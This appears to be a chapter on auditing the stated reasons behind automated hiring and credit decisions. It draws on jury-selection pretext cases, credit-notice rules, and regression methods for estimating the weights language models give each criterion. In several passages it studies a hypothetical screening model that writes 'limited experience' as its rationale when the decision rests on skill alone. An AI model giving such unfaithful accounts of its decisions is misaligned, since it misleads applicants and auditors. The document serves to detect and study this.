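*In the balance* (Fehige, 2005) explains the kitchen scale with butter. If you weigh two lumps together, you get the sum of their separate weights, and adding a lump makes the same difference whatever else is in the pan. The formula from the first section works the same way. Raising experience from 3 to 5 adds 0.6 to anyone's score, including Ana's and Ben's. Under the policy that ignores experience when skill is 8 or higher, the same change adds 0.6 to Ana's score but nothing to Ben's, which stays at 8.7.

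Reasons can change weight between cases and still add up, however. *A Holist Balance Scale* (Tucker, 2022) distinguishes a reason's *default* weight from its *embedded* weight, the weight it has in a particular context. Context sets the embedded weights, which are then added together. In Tucker's example, a benefit to Bert or Ernie counts for 10 units if only one of them can benefit, but if both can, the total is 18. Addition still works if each benefit counts for 9 when the other is present. Similarly, if two certificates on a CV cover much of the same material, each could count for less than it would alone.

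Fehige shows that a defender of fixed weights can often match the holist's verdicts by giving combinations a value of their own. The policy that ignores experience for highly skilled applicants is easy to rewrite like this. Keep the original formula for everyone, and give each applicant with a skill of at least 8 a bonus of

$$0.3 \times (10 - \text{experience}).$$

Ben's bonus is 2.1, which raises his score from 6.6 to 8.7, as before. If his experience rises to 5, he gains 0.6 from the formula and loses 0.6 of the bonus. We can say that inexperience doesn't count against Ben, or that it does and the bonus cancels it. The two descriptions agree on every possible applicant's score, so no experiment on the scores could decide between them. It is probably best to ask how much the total changes when only experience changes. Under either description, the answer is 0.6 for Ana and zero for Ben.

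An employer who appeals to changing weights makes a bigger claim than one who appeals to trade-offs, and should expect to be asked for evidence. In Hoffmann and colleagues' freelancer experiment, fixed weights did almost as well as a more flexible model.

### Four readings of one sentence

"Rejected for limited experience" could mean at least four things. It could state a *sufficient rule*, meaning that the model rejects anyone with limited experience. It could name a *but-for cause*, meaning that the model would have accepted Ana if her experience had been adequate. It could name a *contributing factor*, which lowered her score whether or not it changed the decision. Or it could name the *principal reason*, which lowered her score the most. Some lending laws require lenders to state principal reasons.

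The table compares what each reading predicts about Ben, whose experience is also 3, and about a repaired Ana, whose application is the same except that her experience is adequate. The cutoff does not change.

| Reading | Ben | Repaired Ana | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient rule | Rejected | No prediction | Ben's acceptance |
| But-for cause | No prediction | Accepted | The model still rejects repaired Ana |
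| Contributing factor | No prediction about the decision | Higher score, with either decision | Repaired Ana's score does not rise |
| Principal reason | No prediction about the decision | Higher score, by more than from repairing any other weakness | Her score does not rise, or another repair raises it more |

Ben's case refutes the sufficient rule but not the other readings. To test those, the auditor needs a second version of Ana with her experience raised to 5. In the original example, the model accepts this version, so limited experience was both a but-for cause and a contributing factor. The model from the end of the previous section, which uses only skill and writes "limited experience" regardless, would give her the same score and reject her again. That result alone would refute all the readings that Ben's case leaves open.

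If the auditor sees decisions but no scores, a second rejection is harder to interpret. It rules out a but-for cause, but the repair may have raised Ana's score without taking it to 6. The result also depends on the size of the repair. With an experience rating of 4, she scores 5.8 and the model still rejects her. She needs a rating of about 4.7 to pass. So whether limited experience was a but-for cause depends on how much experience no longer counts as "limited", which the rationale doesn't specify.

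A sufficient rule can also hold when the but-for claim is false. An applicant who scores 2 on every criterion is below the previous section's floor for experience, but raising her experience to 10 would still leave her total too low, at 1.0 + 3.0 + 0.4 = 4.4.

The principal reason depends on what the applicant is compared with. Compared with full marks, Ana lost 2.1 points on experience, 2.0 on skill and 0.4 on writing, so experience is narrowly the principal reason. Compared with Ben, she lost 1.5 points on skill and none on experience. A rationale that names experience as the principal reason is therefore true on the first comparison and false on the second. An auditor has to know which comparison the model's or vendor's rationale refers to before calling it unfaithful.

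If the weights are fixed, Ana's rationale implies that limited experience lowered Ben's score too, and that raising his experience to 5 would add the same 0.6. An auditor who can rerun the model could check this by making that change. If Ben's score doesn't move, the weights aren't fixed, but the rationale given to Ana may still be true.

### What ordinary wording suggests

Schauer's umbrella example supports treating a stated reason as a sufficient rule, since the man implies that he always carries an umbrella when the forecast is for rain. But there are few reasons against carrying an umbrella. Hiring is more like Schauer's statin example, where he allows that other reasons may outweigh the stated one. Dancy doesn't find a hidden rule even in "that is stealing, and therefore you should not do it". He takes it to mean that the act is stealing and is wrong for that reason.

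Schroeder's point about weight suggests that a stated reason must have done more than contribute to the decision. If limited experience had lowered Ana's score by only a twentieth of a point, "rejected for limited experience" would be misleading. Naming only one weakness also suggests that no other weakness mattered more. And an applicant given that reason will probably conclude that she should get more experience and apply again, which is a good plan only if experience was a but-for cause of the rejection or close to one.

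These arguments are about how conversation works, and a survey might find that some applicants do hear a rule. Still, the natural reading of Ana's rationale is probably that she was rejected mainly for her lack of experience. Accepting Ben can't refute that, but rejecting an otherwise identical Ana with more experience could. Other wordings commit an employer to more. "We require at least four years of experience" states a rule, and if Ana had been told this, accepting Ben with only three years would have shown it to be false.

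## How do courts and credit rules treat a reason that was not applied to everyone?

American courts often have to decide whether a stated reason was the real one, and one way is to check who else it applied to. They have developed this method most fully in jury selection, where each side can remove a limited number of potential jurors by *peremptory strikes*, which traditionally need no explanation. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the US Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using these strikes to remove people because of their race. Judges now handle an objection in three steps. The defendant points to signs of discrimination, the prosecutor gives a race-neutral reason for each strike, and the judge decides whether that reason was genuine or a *pretext*, meaning a cover for the real one.

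A judge who finds pretext goes further than the auditor does in challenging Ana's rationale, because the judge also identifies the hidden cause. But the judge must first decide, as the auditor does, whether the stated reason affected the decision at all.

### Miller-El v. Dretke

In 1986, Dallas prosecutors sought the death penalty for Thomas Miller-El, whom they accused of murdering a hotel employee during a robbery. Twenty of the 108 people on the jury panel were Black. Nine of the twenty left for cause or by agreement. The prosecutors struck ten of the remaining eleven, or 91%, and one served. They struck 12% of the eligible panelists who were not Black. *American Constitutionalism*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reprints much of the majority and dissenting opinions from the Supreme Court's 2005 decision in the case.

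One of the ten was Billy Jean Fields, who strongly supported the death penalty. A prosecutor said he struck Fields for believing that anyone could be rehabilitated and for being willing to vote for death only when rehabilitation was impossible. Fields had said that he could vote for death either way. Justice Souter, writing for the majority, pointed to three panelists whom the prosecutors had accepted. Sandra Hearn, who was white, believed in the death penalty for a criminal who "cannot be rehabilitated" and keeps offending. Mary Witt, also white, and Fernando Gutierrez, who was Latino, said that rehabilitation would matter to them too. The prosecutors didn't ask any of the three a follow-up question about rehabilitation.

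Joe Warren, another Black panelist, had mixed feelings about whether execution punished people or relieved them of suffering. The prosecutor struck him, saying that his answers were inconsistent and that he seemed to think death was an easy way out. But Kevin Duke, who served on the jury, had said he would rather die than spend his life in prison without hope of parole. The prosecutors also accepted Sandra Jenkins and Leta Girard, who had said much the same. Souter thought the reason for striking Warren was reasonable on its face but hard to believe, because the prosecutors had accepted the others.

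The majority held that when prosecutors strike a Black panelist for a stated reason that applies equally well to an "otherwise-similar" panelist of another race whom they keep, this is "evidence tending to prove purposeful discrimination". This rule is weaker than the auditor's in two ways. It applies only to people who are otherwise similar, and Ben arguably isn't similar enough to Ana because he has three more points of skill. It also treats the inconsistency only as evidence, which can be outweighed.

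### Matching one reason or all of them

The prosecutors' second reason for striking Warren was that his brother had a criminal conviction. This reason didn't apply to the white panelists with whom the majority compared him. Justice Thomas, dissenting, argued that a fair comparator has to match *all* the reasons the prosecutor gave, but can differ in other respects. The majority replied in a footnote that requiring an exactly identical white juror would make *Batson* unworkable, since potential jurors "are not products of a set of cookie cutters".

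This is the dispute about Ana and Ben in another setting. Suppose a prosecutor gives each panelist penalty points, 3 for mixed feelings about execution and 2 for a convicted relative, and strikes anyone with 5. He strikes Warren and keeps Duke, and both reasons he gives for striking Warren are true. So Thomas is right that a match on one reason can't prove pretext, but the majority didn't say it could. A prosecutor who dislikes mixed feelings will tend to strike more of the people who have them than one who doesn't care. Each such person he keeps without even asking a follow-up question therefore counts a little against his explanation.

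Thomas's rule would also make a strike harder to challenge by comparison the more reasons a prosecutor gave. If a prosecutor gave five trivial reasons for every strike, almost no other panelist would match all five.

Some of Thomas's other objections also apply to screening. Duke and Girard came up late in jury selection, when the prosecutors had fewer strikes left and had to use them more selectively, much like an employer whose cutoff moves. Hearn's father was an FBI agent, and she admired the police officers she met through work, so she had strengths to weigh against her views on rehabilitation. Thomas also complained that the majority had left out Penny Crowson, a white panelist whom the prosecutors struck and who had said she probably wouldn't impose the death penalty if she thought there was a chance of rehabilitation. An auditor who looks only for accepted applicants with Ana's weakness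 similarly leaves out the rejected ones, who are evidence in the model's favour.

### A reason for keeping someone

Souter wrote that when race is in issue, a prosecutor must "stand or fall on the plausibility of the reasons he gives". A court can't uphold the strike of a juror by supplying a better reason later. It is less clear whether the prosecutor may later explain why he *kept* the juror used for comparison. A federal appeals court split nine to five on that question in 2018.

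In *Chamberlin v. Fisher*, a Mississippi prosecutor had struck two Black panelists, Sturgis and Minor, over three questionnaire answers that suggested unease about announcing a death verdict or a wish for more proof than the law requires. The prosecutor accepted Cooper, a white panelist who gave the same three answers. But on another question Cooper circled "Strongly Favor" for the death penalty, where Sturgis had circled "Generally Favor" and Minor "No Opinion". Clement (2018), writing for the majority, held that the prosecutor could rely on this difference. She imagined Jurors A, B and C, who all have doubts about the burden of proof. The prosecutor plans to strike all three, then makes an exception for C, whose strong support for the death penalty has, in her words, "redeemed" the other answer. She also noted that the prosecutor had accepted Carter, a Black panelist who gave worse answers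 than Sturgis and Minor on two of the three questions but also strongly favoured the death penalty.

Judge Costa, dissenting, called this a new reason under another name. Suppose a prosecutor says he struck jurors A and B for wearing hats in court, but he kept C, who also wore one. If he kept C because C was more supportive of the death penalty, then wearing a hat was not enough to get a juror struck. His full reason for striking A and B was that they wore hats and were less supportive of the death penalty, and he should have said so.

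Both judges could be right about Ana. As Clement would argue, the model could accept Ben because he scored 9 for skill, even though limited experience really did lower Ana's score. But Ben's score also shows that Ana's moderate skill was part of why she failed, and the rationale left that out, which supports Costa's argument. In the terms of the first section, Costa shows that the reason was incomplete, while the auditor needs to show that it was unsound.

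Costa's stronger worry was that if every recorded characteristic is available afterwards, some difference between two people will nearly always turn up. Clement answered that the prosecutor is limited to what is already on record, can't change the original reasons, and must still persuade the court that the difference was big enough to redeem the shared fault. The last of these conditions does most of the work, and a court has no weights to apply it with. Clement saw a problem on the other side too. If prosecutors can't explain their exceptions, they have an incentive to give vaguer reasons, which are harder to compare with anything. (A later section returns to vague appeals to overall judgment.)

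### One piece of evidence among several

The majority in *Miller-El* had much more evidence than the comparisons. Texas lets either side shuffle the order in which panelists are questioned, and the prosecutors did so when Black panelists were near the front. They described an execution in graphic detail to 53% of Black panelists and 6% of white ones before asking for their views on the death penalty. They marked each panelist's race on a card, and their office had for decades followed a policy of excluding Black jurors.

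The two sides argued over the graphic description by comparing how many of the prosecutors' choices each theory explained. The State said it used the description on people who were ambivalent about the death penalty. Souter found that 86% of Black panelists who were ambivalent or opposed had heard it, compared with 30% of nonblack ones. Thomas read some of the questionnaires differently and got 73% and 50%. By his count, ambivalence explained how prosecutors had treated 23 of 27 panelists, and the majority's theory explained 18. Whichever count was better, comparing theories across many panelists is sounder than arguing from a single pair, because it includes the cases that don't fit as well as those that do.

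*Snyder v. Louisiana* (2008) rested more heavily on comparison. A prosecutor said he had struck a Black student teacher partly because the man was worried about missing work and might favour a quick verdict, but the prosecutor had accepted white jurors whose obligations seemed at least as pressing. The Court found pretext, but warned that comparisons made years later from a written record can mislead, because questions at the time might have shown that the jurors weren't comparable. An auditor working from stored applications has the same difficulty.

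The U.S. Supreme Court's *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019) is the clearest statement that a comparison is only one item of evidence. The same prosecutor had tried Curtis Flowers six times for the same murders. The Court relied on four facts:

- Over the six trials, the State had used its strikes against 41 of the 42 Black panelists it could have struck.
- At the sixth trial, it struck five of six.
- It asked the five it struck 145 questions, and asked the 11 white jurors who served 12 questions in total.
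- It struck Carolyn Wright, a Black panelist, partly for knowing defense witnesses, but accepted white panelists who also knew many people in the case.

Wright was connected to 34 people in the case, and the three white panelists to 31, 27 and 18. Thomas dissented again. By Flowers's own count, Wright knew 19 defense witnesses, while one of the white panelists knew 14 and the others about 6 each. The furniture store where the murders took place had also sued her over a debt, and the white panelists had friends or acquaintances among the victims' families. A prosecutor weighing all of this could well have preferred the white panelists. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the strike might have been permissible in a different context, and declined to say that any one of the four facts would have been enough on its own to require reversal.

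Weak evidence of pretext can add up. Suppose a mismatch is 5/3 times as likely if a reason was a pretext as if it was honest. Someone who starts out thinking pretext and honesty equally likely should put the chance of pretext at 62.5% after seeing the mismatch, and at about 89% after four independent pieces of evidence of that strength. Courts don't calculate like this, and the four facts in *Flowers* were neither equally strong nor fully independent. As with job applicants, the calculation also fails if the defense found the mismatch by searching the whole panel for one.

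The U.S. Supreme Court's latest ruling, *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026), did not change these rules, including the standard for a comparator. A Mississippi judge had accepted the prosecutor's reasons for striking four of five Black panelists without letting the defense argue that those reasons were pretexts. The reasons included that one panelist had come back from a break 15 minutes late and that two had brothers convicted of violent offenses. The justices held, five to four, that the defendant had not given up his right to make the argument, but they did not decide whether the reasons were genuine. According to a footnote in the ruling, showing that the prosecutor accepted similar white jurors is often the only way to prove a violation at the third step.

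### Comparators at work

Clement notes that the three steps of *Batson* came from employment law. The two fields still borrow from each other. In the Texas Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Davis v. Fisk Electric Company*, Jefferson applied *Miller-El* to a civil suit by a Black employee who said his company had fired him because of his race. The company's lawyers had struck five of the six Black members of the jury panel and only one of the other members.

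An employee who claims discrimination often points to a colleague of another race or sex whom the employer treated better. US courts require the two to be "similarly situated", but disagree about how similar they must be. In *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the case of a Black police detective who had survived a heart attack. Her doctor advised against a training exercise that involved a Taser shock, and the city put her on unpaid leave and then fired her. She compared herself with two white male officers who had failed fitness tests and got 90 days to fix the problem. The court held that an employee and her comparators must be similar "in all material respects". Ordinarily, they will have done the same basic thing, under the same policy and the same supervisor, and have similar work histories. The two officers didn't qualify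 as comparators because different policies applied to them and their problems looked fixable.

The Seventh Circuit had taken a looser view in *Coleman v. Donahoe* (2012). It asks whether the differences between the people being compared are large enough to make the comparison useless. If not, a jury decides how much they matter.

In *Lewis*, the plaintiff had to identify a close enough comparator to use the standard three-step method at all. A strict test at that point keeps out many misleading pairs like Ana and Ben, but it also discards pairs that would have provided weak evidence. Later in 2019, a panel of the same court still let Lewis's case go forward on what it called a "convincing mosaic" of other circumstantial evidence, which is close to how the Supreme Court reasoned in *Flowers*.

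### Principal reasons in credit notices

Unlike prosecutors, lenders must explain a rejection even when no one suspects discrimination. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a rejected applicant to a statement of the principal, specific reasons. The lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary sets no required number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, which is a requirement of faithfulness in much the sense used here.

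The commentary has separate rules for two kinds of system. For a credit scoring system, the reasons must come from the factors scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. One acceptable way to find the principal reasons is to look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed. Another is to make the same comparison with the average of all applicants.

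These two methods can give different main reasons. Suppose a lender scores Ana with the same formula as before, but with income in place of skill, years in her job in place of experience, and savings in place of writing. Ana scores 6, 3 and 8. The first method compares her with people who just pass. If they average 7, 5 and 5, she is 0.5 points behind on income and 0.6 behind on years in her job, so her main reason is her short time in the job. The second method compares her with all applicants. If they average 7, 4 and 5, she is still 0.5 behind on income but only 0.3 behind on years in her job, so her main reason is her income. The lender may use either method. Both compare Ana with an average, not with another applicant such as Ben.

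A *judgmental system* is any system that isn't an empirically derived, statistically sound scoring system. For these systems, the commentary requires only that the reasons relate to factors in the applicant's record that the person making the decision actually reviewed. It gives no method for working out which factor mattered most, although the true weights are hardest to know in this category. A general-purpose language model that evaluates a loan file would probably count as a judgmental system, although the commentary was evidently written for human loan officers.

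If a lender automatically rejects anyone with a past bankruptcy, for example, it must disclose that specific factor. For other factors, the lender does not have to explain how or why they counted against the applicant. A notice can list "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short, so the applicant cannot tell whether she fell below a minimum or lost a few points.

These notice rules don't require the lender to check whether it accepted other applicants with the same weakness. A rejected applicant can't check either, because she sees only her own notice. Bank examiners can, because they have access to the files. Under fair-lending procedures that US regulators issued in 2009, examiners look for accepted applicants who appear no better qualified than a rejected applicant from a protected group, then ask the lender to explain the different outcomes.

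## How can the weight a model gives each criterion be estimated from its decisions?

An auditor who can run a screening model can estimate the weight it gives each criterion by *policy capturing*, which means collecting many decisions on applicants whose features the auditor knows, then regressing the decisions on those features. A court applying Clement's ruling has no such weights to use when deciding whether a juror's strength was big enough to outweigh a shared fault. Policy capturing requires more access than comparing Ana with Ben, which needed only a file of old applications.

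### Twenty-seven invented applicants

Suppose the auditor doesn't know the formula that rejected Ana but can now submit new applications. The auditor picks three values (3, 6 and 9) for each of skill, experience and writing, and creates one application for every combination, 27 in all. In this *full factorial design*, each experience value appears equally often with every skill value and every writing value. Experienced and inexperienced applicants therefore have the same skill and writing values on average.

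If the model returns scores, the auditor fits

$$\text{score}_i = b_0 + b_1\,\text{skill}_i + b_2\,\text{experience}_i + b_3\,\text{writing}_i + e_i,$$

choosing the values of $b$ that make the sum of the squared errors $e_i$ as small as possible. The nine applicants with an experience of 9 outscore the nine with an experience of 3 by 1.8 points on average. Spread over 6 points of experience, that gives $b_2 = 0.3$, which is the true weight.

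If the model returns only decisions, the auditor uses logistic regression, where $p_i$ is the chance of acceptance:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = b_0 + b_1\,\text{skill}_i + b_2\,\text{experience}_i + b_3\,\text{writing}_i.$$

The model accepts 3 of the 9 applicants with an experience score of 3, 5 of the 9 with a 6, and 7 of the 9 with a 9. The file on Ana and Ben was also consistent with a second model, which decides on skill alone but writes "limited experience" anyway. That model accepts 3 of the 9 applicants at every level of experience, so its weight for experience is zero and its rationale is unsound.

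The auditor can also add terms for interactions and floors:

$$\text{score} = b_0 + \sum_j b_j x_j + \sum_{j<k} c_{jk}\,x_j x_k + \sum_j d_j\,\mathbf{1}[x_j < f_j].$$

Here $c_{jk}$ measures how much the effect of criterion $j$ depends on criterion $k$, and $d_j$ is the drop for applicants below the floor $f_j$. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The auditor has to guess the floor or try several values. Ten criteria have 45 pairwise interactions, and a full factorial design with three levels of each criterion would need 59,049 applications.

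Adding terms to a regression always improves its fit to the data used to estimate it, even when the terms are useless, so the auditor should hold some cases back and test the regression's predictions on them. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each described by four attributes. They fitted a logistic regression to the differences between the options in 400 problems and tested it on 100 others, where it correctly predicted 80.4% of the choices. Multiplying an attribute's weight by the difference between the two options on that attribute gives its contribution to a single choice, which the auditor can compare with the language model's stated reason.

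### From perception to bail hearings

Psychologists developed this method to study human judgment. Egon Brunswik held that we judge things we can't observe directly by combining several imperfect cues. In his *lens model*, the cues fan out from the object and converge again on the judgment, like light passing through a lens. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe how Hammond applied the model to clinicians in 1955. One of his students had asked ten clinicians to judge patients' intelligence from inkblot tests. A weighted sum of the cues, fitted to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients, predicted that clinician's judgments of 39 others with a median correlation of 0.85.

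Dhami and Peter Ayton's 2001 study of British bail decisions shows the standard procedure. They gave 81 judges 41 hypothetical cases that varied on nine features, such as the seriousness of the offence. Seven cases were repeats, to measure how consistently each judge decided, and another seven were for testing the fitted policies. The repeats matter because no formula can reliably predict someone who decides the same case differently each time. Screening models need repeats too, although there was little randomness in the freelancer study by Hoffmann and colleagues, where only 2.48% of the combinations got different scores across three runs.

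### What yes-or-no answers hide

Decisions reveal much less about weights than scores do. A model with weights of 0.50 for skill, 0.45 for experience and 0.05 for writing, and the same cutoff of 6, would make the same decisions as the original on all 27 invented applicants and on Ana and Ben. But if Ana's experience rose to 5, the original would give her 6.1 and accept her, while the second model would give her 5.65 and reject her. The auditor would need more applications near the cutoff to tell the two models apart.

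Roy and colleagues found the same difficulty in real models. They tested whether each job's three required qualifications had equal effects, using 14 jobs and four models. The scores showed unequal effects in 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model, but the yes-or-no decisions showed them in only 15. For the backend engineering job, removing the evidence of database skills lowered the score by about 20 points with GPT-OSS-120B, 8 with MiniMax-M3 and 4 with each of the other two models.

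Logistic regression has a further problem when a model is perfectly consistent. If some weighted sum separates accepted applicants from rejected ones without error, doubling all the weights improves the fit, so the estimates grow without limit. Ridge regression prevents this by penalizing large weights, but it can't help much when a model accepts very few applicants. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025), a study of college admissions, omits Llama from one regression because the model admitted so few of the synthetic applicants.

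### Real pools and tangled criteria

An auditor could skip the invented applications and run the regression on real ones. The trouble is that real criteria tend to rise and fall together. The variance of an estimated weight is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat b_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,s_j^2\,(1-R_j^2)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors, $n$ the number of applicants, $s_j^2$ the variance of the criterion, and $R_j^2$ the share of that variance which the other criteria predict. In a full factorial design, $R_j^2$ is zero. If skill and experience have a correlation of 0.9 and writing is independent of both, $R_j^2$ is 0.81 for experience, and the auditor needs about five times as many applicants for the same precision. If the correlation were perfect, the auditor could learn that skill and experience are worth 0.8 together, but never how the 0.8 divides between them.

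When criteria are correlated, regression can also give weight to one the decision-maker never saw. Hoffman (1960) gives an example with two cues in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*. A judge's ratings correlate 0.4 with the first cue and zero with the second, and the cues correlate 0.707 with each other. Regression gives the cues standardised weights of 0.8 and −0.566, and the second would get the same weight even if the judge had never seen it. Similarly, an audit of a model could find a large weight for *father's income* even if the model never received it.

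One precaution is to limit the regression to information the model was given. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) regresses cover-letter scores on writing style, but leaves out the letter's similarity to the applicant's CV because the evaluating models were not given the CV.

### Fitted policies of language models

Hoffmann and colleagues used a factorial design to remove these correlations. They paired each of 10,800 invented freelancers with each of 16 project briefs, giving 172,800 combinations. They then regressed Gemini's average score for each pair on how the freelancer differed from a reference candidate who matched the brief in every respect. The random forest explained slightly more of the variation in scores than the weighted sum did ($R^2$ of 0.93 against 0.90), but it was evaluated on the same data used to fit it, so part of this advantage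 may be overfitting. For writers of search-engine content, the weighted sum still explained 86.5% of the variation.

To see whether the weights differed between demographic groups, they added a group indicator $G$ and multiplied it by every feature:

$$\text{score} = \alpha + \theta G + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \sum_k \phi_k\,(x_k G) + e.$$

A feature's weight is $\beta_k$ for the reference group and $\beta_k + \phi_k$ for the other group. Having no reputation on the platform lowered scores by about 1.2 points for men with European names, and by 0.068 points more for men with Arabic names. Gemini penalised women more than men for asking below the client's daily rate, and less than men for asking above it. Any average gap between men's and women's scores was too small to detect, so an audit of averages alone would have missed this difference in weights. Differences this small could explain a mismatch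 between two applicants only if one of them was very close to the cutoff.

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, compared the policies of several models with those of the institutions whose decisions they might take over. They fitted the same ridge logistic regression to the institution's past decisions and to each model's decisions on the same cases, and compared the two lists of weights by their cosine,

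$$\cos\theta = \frac{\beta_{\text{org}}\cdot\beta_{\text{LLM}}}{\lVert\beta_{\text{org}}\rVert\,\lVert\beta_{\text{LLM}}\rVert}.$$

A cosine of 1 means the weights are in the same proportions, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. On 1,000 fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the cosines for ten models ranged from −0.21 (GPT-5.4-nano) to 0.84 (GPT-5.4-mini).

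Their other test used a German dataset of consumer credit cases. The table shows five models' results on 600 of them, half of which the lender had classed as good risks. Predictability, measured on held-out cases, is the chance that the fitted equation ranks a randomly chosen case the model approved above a randomly chosen case it rejected.

| Model | Approved | Predictability | Cosine with the lender's weights |
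|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 5.5% | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.5% | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 50.5% | 0.94 | −0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.0% | 0.93 | −0.03 |

The models' decisions were far from random and were easier to predict than the lender's own (0.78), but none of the models weighted the information similarly to the lender. DeepSeek's weights should be read with some caution because they are based on only 33 approvals. The cosine also does not reflect the cutoff. Two models with identical weights would have a cosine of 1 even if one approved 5% of applicants and the other 68%, so an auditor needs both the intercept and the weights to tell whether a given applicant should have passed.

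Changing the prompt changed some of the weights. When Weller and Barkett described the lender's policy to the models, the average share of weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35. The share on sex and marital status stayed at about 0.08, half the lender's share. The fitted weights therefore describe a model with a particular prompt, and an auditor who tests a vendor's model with a different prompt from the vendor's may estimate weights that the model never applied to Ana.

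### Is Ben's acceptance surprising?

With fitted weights, the auditor can ask whether the model accepted someone it would normally have rejected. Suppose the model is a little noisy and a logistic regression gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -24 + 2.0\,\text{skill} + 1.2\,\text{experience} + 0.8\,\text{writing}.$$

The weights are in the same proportions as before, and an applicant with an overall score of 6 has an even chance. The table adds an applicant, Cal, who is as inexperienced as Ana and Ben.

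| Applicant | Skill | Experience | Writing | Predicted chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 3 | 8 | 12% | Reject |
| Ben | 9 | 3 | 6 | 92% | Accept |
| Cal | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4% | Accept |

Cal's acceptance is the one to investigate, although the raw cross-applicant test counts Ben's as an equally good counterexample to Ana's rationale. The weights predict Ben's acceptance, even though experience counts for a good deal. By the same equation, raising Ana's experience to 5 would lift her chance from 12% to 60%, which supports the reason she was given.

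A single case like Cal's could be due to chance, and an auditor who searches a large enough file will find a few. A better test is to add up the predicted chances of acceptance for everyone with the same weakness. Suppose 40 applicants have an experience score of 3 or less, and their predicted chances $p_i$ sum to 9. The standard deviation of the number accepted is $\sqrt{\sum p_i(1-p_i)}$, say 2. Ten acceptances would be unremarkable, but 17 would be four standard deviations above the expected number. That would suggest that the model counted limited experience less heavily against these applicants than it usually does, or that they shared some strength the auditor hadn't recorded.

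The auditor has to estimate the weights from decisions about other applicants. If the auditor fits an ordinary logistic regression to the same 40 people and includes an indicator for limited experience, the predicted number of acceptances in that group will equal the actual number, whatever the language model decided.

### A good fit and the wrong process

Hoffman warned in 1960 that an equation can predict a judgment without describing how the judge reached it. For positive scores, $X+Y$ and $\sqrt{X^2+Y^2+2XY}$ are always equal, so no set of judgments could show which one a judge was using. He called such equations *paramorphic*, a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite, for example, have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so the formula is correct for both but doesn't distinguish them.

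Additive equations are especially likely to fit a model's scores well even when they misdescribe how it weighs the criteria. The policy described earlier ignores experience once skill reaches 8, yet a plain weighted sum fitted to its scores for the 27 invented applicants has an $R^2$ of 0.94, higher than Hoffmann and colleagues found for Gemini. The sum gives experience a weight of 0.2, although the true weight is 0.3 for some applicants and zero for the rest. It also predicts a passing score of 6.2 for Ana, when the policy gives her 5.5.

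The 0.2 is an average. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, who had 18 models rate 32 applicant profiles ten times each for credit, hiring and housing, points out that in a balanced design the additive coefficient for a two-level attribute equals

$$\tau_j = \text{average over } x_{-j} \text{ of } \big[\mu(1, x_{-j}) - \mu(0, x_{-j})\big],$$

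where $\mu$ is the mean rating and $x_{-j}$ stands for all the other attributes. This holds whether or not the model adds anything up. The coefficient is a true statement about the average effect of a criterion, but Ana's rationale is about its effect on her.

Averages are worst at revealing floors. Suppose the model follows Ana's formula but also rejects anyone with an experience score below 3, and the auditor submits all 1,331 combinations of whole-number scores from 0 to 10. The floor changes only 44 decisions, including the rejection of Dee, whose overall score was 6.9, so a weighted sum without the floor can still get 96.7% of decisions right. The auditor can learn more from where the errors fall than from how many there are, because here they are all applicants with experience scores below 3 whom the weighted sum accepts and the model rejects.

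Research on human judges shows how hard it is to tell from fit alone whether a judge looks for patterns among factors or just adds them up. Hoffman describes a psychologist who claimed to look for patterns among personality scores. An equation built to match that description, with interactions and extra emphasis on extreme scores, correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's judgments, but a plain weighted sum reached 0.91. Other researchers failed to find nonlinearity in a widely used set of clinical judgments collected by Paul Meehl. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* later reported a better fit to the same data, using a model based on how widely each patient's scores were scattered, and attributed the earlier failures to a lack of good nonlinear models. Similarly, the random forest's small gain doesn't rule out a rare pattern in Gemini's scores.

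An equation's predictive success is also weak evidence of the exact weights. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, equal weights on three measures of graduate applicants predicted later faculty ratings better than weights estimated from half the sample and tested on the rest. This is partly because different weights can produce similar scores. If Ana's three criteria are independent and vary equally, scores from the original formula and from one with equal weights have a correlation of 0.94. If each pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the scores rises to 0.98. An auditor therefore can't tell from the equation's predictive success whether experience weighs 0.3 or 0.33.

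### Invented profiles and real CVs

Brunswik would probably have objected to the 27 invented applicants. He thought researchers should sample cases from the environment they want to draw conclusions about. A factorial design deliberately includes combinations that are rare among real applicants and counts them as heavily as common ones. Hoffmann and colleagues accept this drawback in order to isolate each effect. They also note that their profiles were more structured than typical CVs. When a profile lists "0–2 years" of experience, the model doesn't have to find the figure in a career history, where it might make mistakes.

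Presentation can strongly affect a model's decisions when it reads prose. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, rewrote synthetic CVs without changing the qualifications, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. Llama-3.1-8B, the best of six small open models at picking the stronger candidate, reversed its choice in 29.6% of comparisons. Larger models may be more consistent. But if a vendor's model behaves like this, Ana and Ben could get different results because of their layouts, and a regression on skill, experience and writing would treat the difference as noise.

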